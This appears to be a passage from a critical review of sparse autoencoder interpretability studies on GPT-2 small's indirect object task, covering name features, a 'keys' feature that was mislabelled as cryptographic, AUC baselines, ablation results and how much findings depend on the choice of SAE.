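A feature that fires reliably might be useful for monitoring a model even if removing it has little effect. Munigety tested each feature on 50 prompts where its name was the answer and 200 where the name did not appear, and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random prompt from the first group activates the feature more strongly than a random prompt from the second. Guessing would score 0.5. All ten features scored 1.00, and they scored the same with new objects and the new sentence.

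This test is too easy because a feature that merely recorded an earlier "Mary" would also score 1.00. Prompts where Mary is the distractor would be fairer negative examples. The features would probably do well on those too, since they fired only weakly on the original prompts when their name was the distractor, but the monitoring results don't show this.

Munigety estimates what such a monitor would save a company whose model drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. On assumed costs, the expected loss falls from $1,000 to $8.96 per 1,000 queries. But the model made no such errors in the experiments, and the calculation equates detecting a name with detecting a mistake, so no evidence supports the estimated saving.

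### The feature for "cryptographic keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi started from the model's failures instead. They tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with 29 names, eight objects and four sentence forms, and it answered 239 correctly. They then searched the 24,576 features of a public SAE on layer 8 for differences between the prompts the model got wrong and those it got right. After correction for multiple testing, 146 features differed significantly.

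Feature 17,491 had the largest difference, with a Cohen's d of 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, labels it as related to cryptographic keys.

None of the prompts concerned cryptography, but 45 contained the object "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of these and succeeded on three. The feature was active on the same number of failures and successes. Dividing the totals by these counts gives an average activation of about 14.9 on the failures and 14.5 on the successes. The feature therefore tracks the word "keys", whether or not the model answers correctly.

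The feature's output direction supports this reading. The tokens it promotes most include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". A simpler explanation is that these complete "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding", although Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate them with cryptography. The feature seems to detect "key" in general and help predict what follows it, so even the database's label is probably too narrow.

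How the researchers measured activation makes the confound worse. They averaged each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt, expecting the final position to dominate, but a plain average weights all three equally. If a prompt ends "gave the keys to", the last three tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so the average includes the word itself. A feature with an activation of 45 on "keys" and 0 on the other two tokens would average 15, very close to the recorded values. The result may therefore be no evidence of what the model represents at "to", where it predicts the name.

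The failures may occur because GPT-2 small predicts "the" after "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house", rather than the wrong name. The study counts this as a failure even if the model still prefers Mary to John. Munigety's results weakly support this explanation, since the new objects in that study included "a key". If that one object in seven had reversed the model's preference between the names, the average logit difference should have fallen to roughly 2.7, but it was 3.47.

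This scoring also explains much of the gap between the two studies' accuracy figures, 100% and 79.7%, because Munigety compared only the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that published IOI results may hide large differences between objects, because they took their eight objects from the original task. But almost all of the original templates put "a" before the object, which doesn't fit "keys", and the original study mainly measured the logit difference between the two names.

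### Three checks on the "keys" feature

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought the feature might interfere with the model's choice of name. They tested this by removing the feature at every position in the "keys" prompts, but the failures remained. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one answer. Accuracy is a coarse measure, so a change in the logit difference could have gone unnoticed. Other features may carry the same word.

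Their second check compared SAE features with the raw activations. They trained classifiers to predict failure and measured the AUC.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Feature 17,491 | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations | 0.929 |

The SAE made the signal easier to name, but did not improve the prediction. The text of the prompt would have been an even more revealing baseline. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" catches 42 of the 61 failures (68.9%) and clears 236 of the 239 successes (98.7%). For a yes-or-no rule like this, the AUC is the average of the two rates:

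$$\frac{0.689 + 0.987}{2} = 0.838$$

This is almost the same score as feature 17,491 gets, so the feature predicts failure no better than searching the prompt for one word. Adding the next nine features does not improve the prediction, presumably because they respond to the same prompts.

For the third check, the researchers generated new sets of prompts with four other random seeds. The failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3% across all five sets, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. The researchers take this as a sign that the choice of feature is unreliable. The instability is probably less serious than it sounds, because the three features that ranked first in the other sets were second, third and fifth in the original, with nearly the same d (2.78 to 2.90). These features may all respond to "keys", in which case small changes in the prompts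 could reorder them.

When the researchers excluded the "keys" prompts, only five features passed the correction, and the largest d was about 1.4. Feature 10,036, from the full set, was more active on successes than on failures (2.75 against 1.19), and it fires most strongly on words such as "to", "unto" and "onto". Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it reflects the model's name-moving circuit, but it looks more like a feature for the lead-in, which would fire after "gave a drink to" whether or not a name followed. They did not remove the feature, so its effect on the answer is unknown.

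### Where the evidence agreed and where it clashed

| Evidence | Munigety's name features | Feature 17,491 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firing | Strong when the name is the answer, weak when it is the distractor | On the 45 "keys" prompts, equally strong on failures and successes |
| Output direction | No measurement | Promotes completions of "key" |
| Removal | Weakens the preference for the matching name | Doesn't repair the failures |
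| New prompts | Firing persists, but the effect of removal halves | The failures persist, but other features rank first |

For Munigety's features, the removal test supported the firing evidence on the original prompts but not on the new sentence. Without the removal test, the features would have looked equally good on both. For feature 17,491, firing and output direction both indicated that the feature concerns the word "key". The removal test conflicted with that evidence only if the evidence was taken to support the stronger claim that the feature makes the model fail.

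Based on the two studies, feature 17,491 needs a new label. "Mary" is still a reasonable label for feature 622, but any claim about its effect needs to include the wording of the prompts.

### The same gap in other SAEs

A feature's effect can also depend on the SAE that researchers use to find it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined features for single tokens in six models. They removed each feature and measured the logit of its token at positions where the feature was active. As a control, they also removed random features of similar activation strength, which neither May study did. Removing the token's own feature lowered its logit significantly more than removing random features did in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across the full depth of five models.

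Removing a feature for a proper noun often had little effect on the noun's logit. It lowered the logit by 0.07 on average, and only 13% of these features changed it by more than 0.1. This average isn't comparable with Munigety's 0.67, because many of these features probably fire on the name itself, and the next word is seldom the same name.

In Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with one family of SAEs but only 9 of 26 with another, so the choice of SAE made a difference. Cho and colleagues also report that a token's rank recovered almost completely after removal with a third family, but their main results for that family come from other models, which could explain the difference. Munigety used only one SAE, and another might have given a "Mary" feature with a larger or smaller effect.

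Conversely, a feature can fail to fire for a concept but still change the output when it is forced on. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows this in a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, $v$ and $-v$. The SAE learned one feature per pair, which fired only on the positive side. For one concept on the negative side, the SAE feature's direction matched almost perfectly except for its sign (a cosine similarity of -0.9997), yet the feature never fired when that concept was present. Removing the feature had no effect, but forcing it on with a negative sign strongly raised the correct output.

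A researcher who only amplified a name feature could wrongly conclude that the model normally uses it. Bal also compared 83 concepts with the features of the public layer-8 SAE that contains feature 17,491. Only seven concepts had a reasonably close match, and one of the matching features never fired on its concept's prompts. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but they support Bal's advice to test a feature separately for monitoring and for steering, and to repeat both tests after retraining the SAE.
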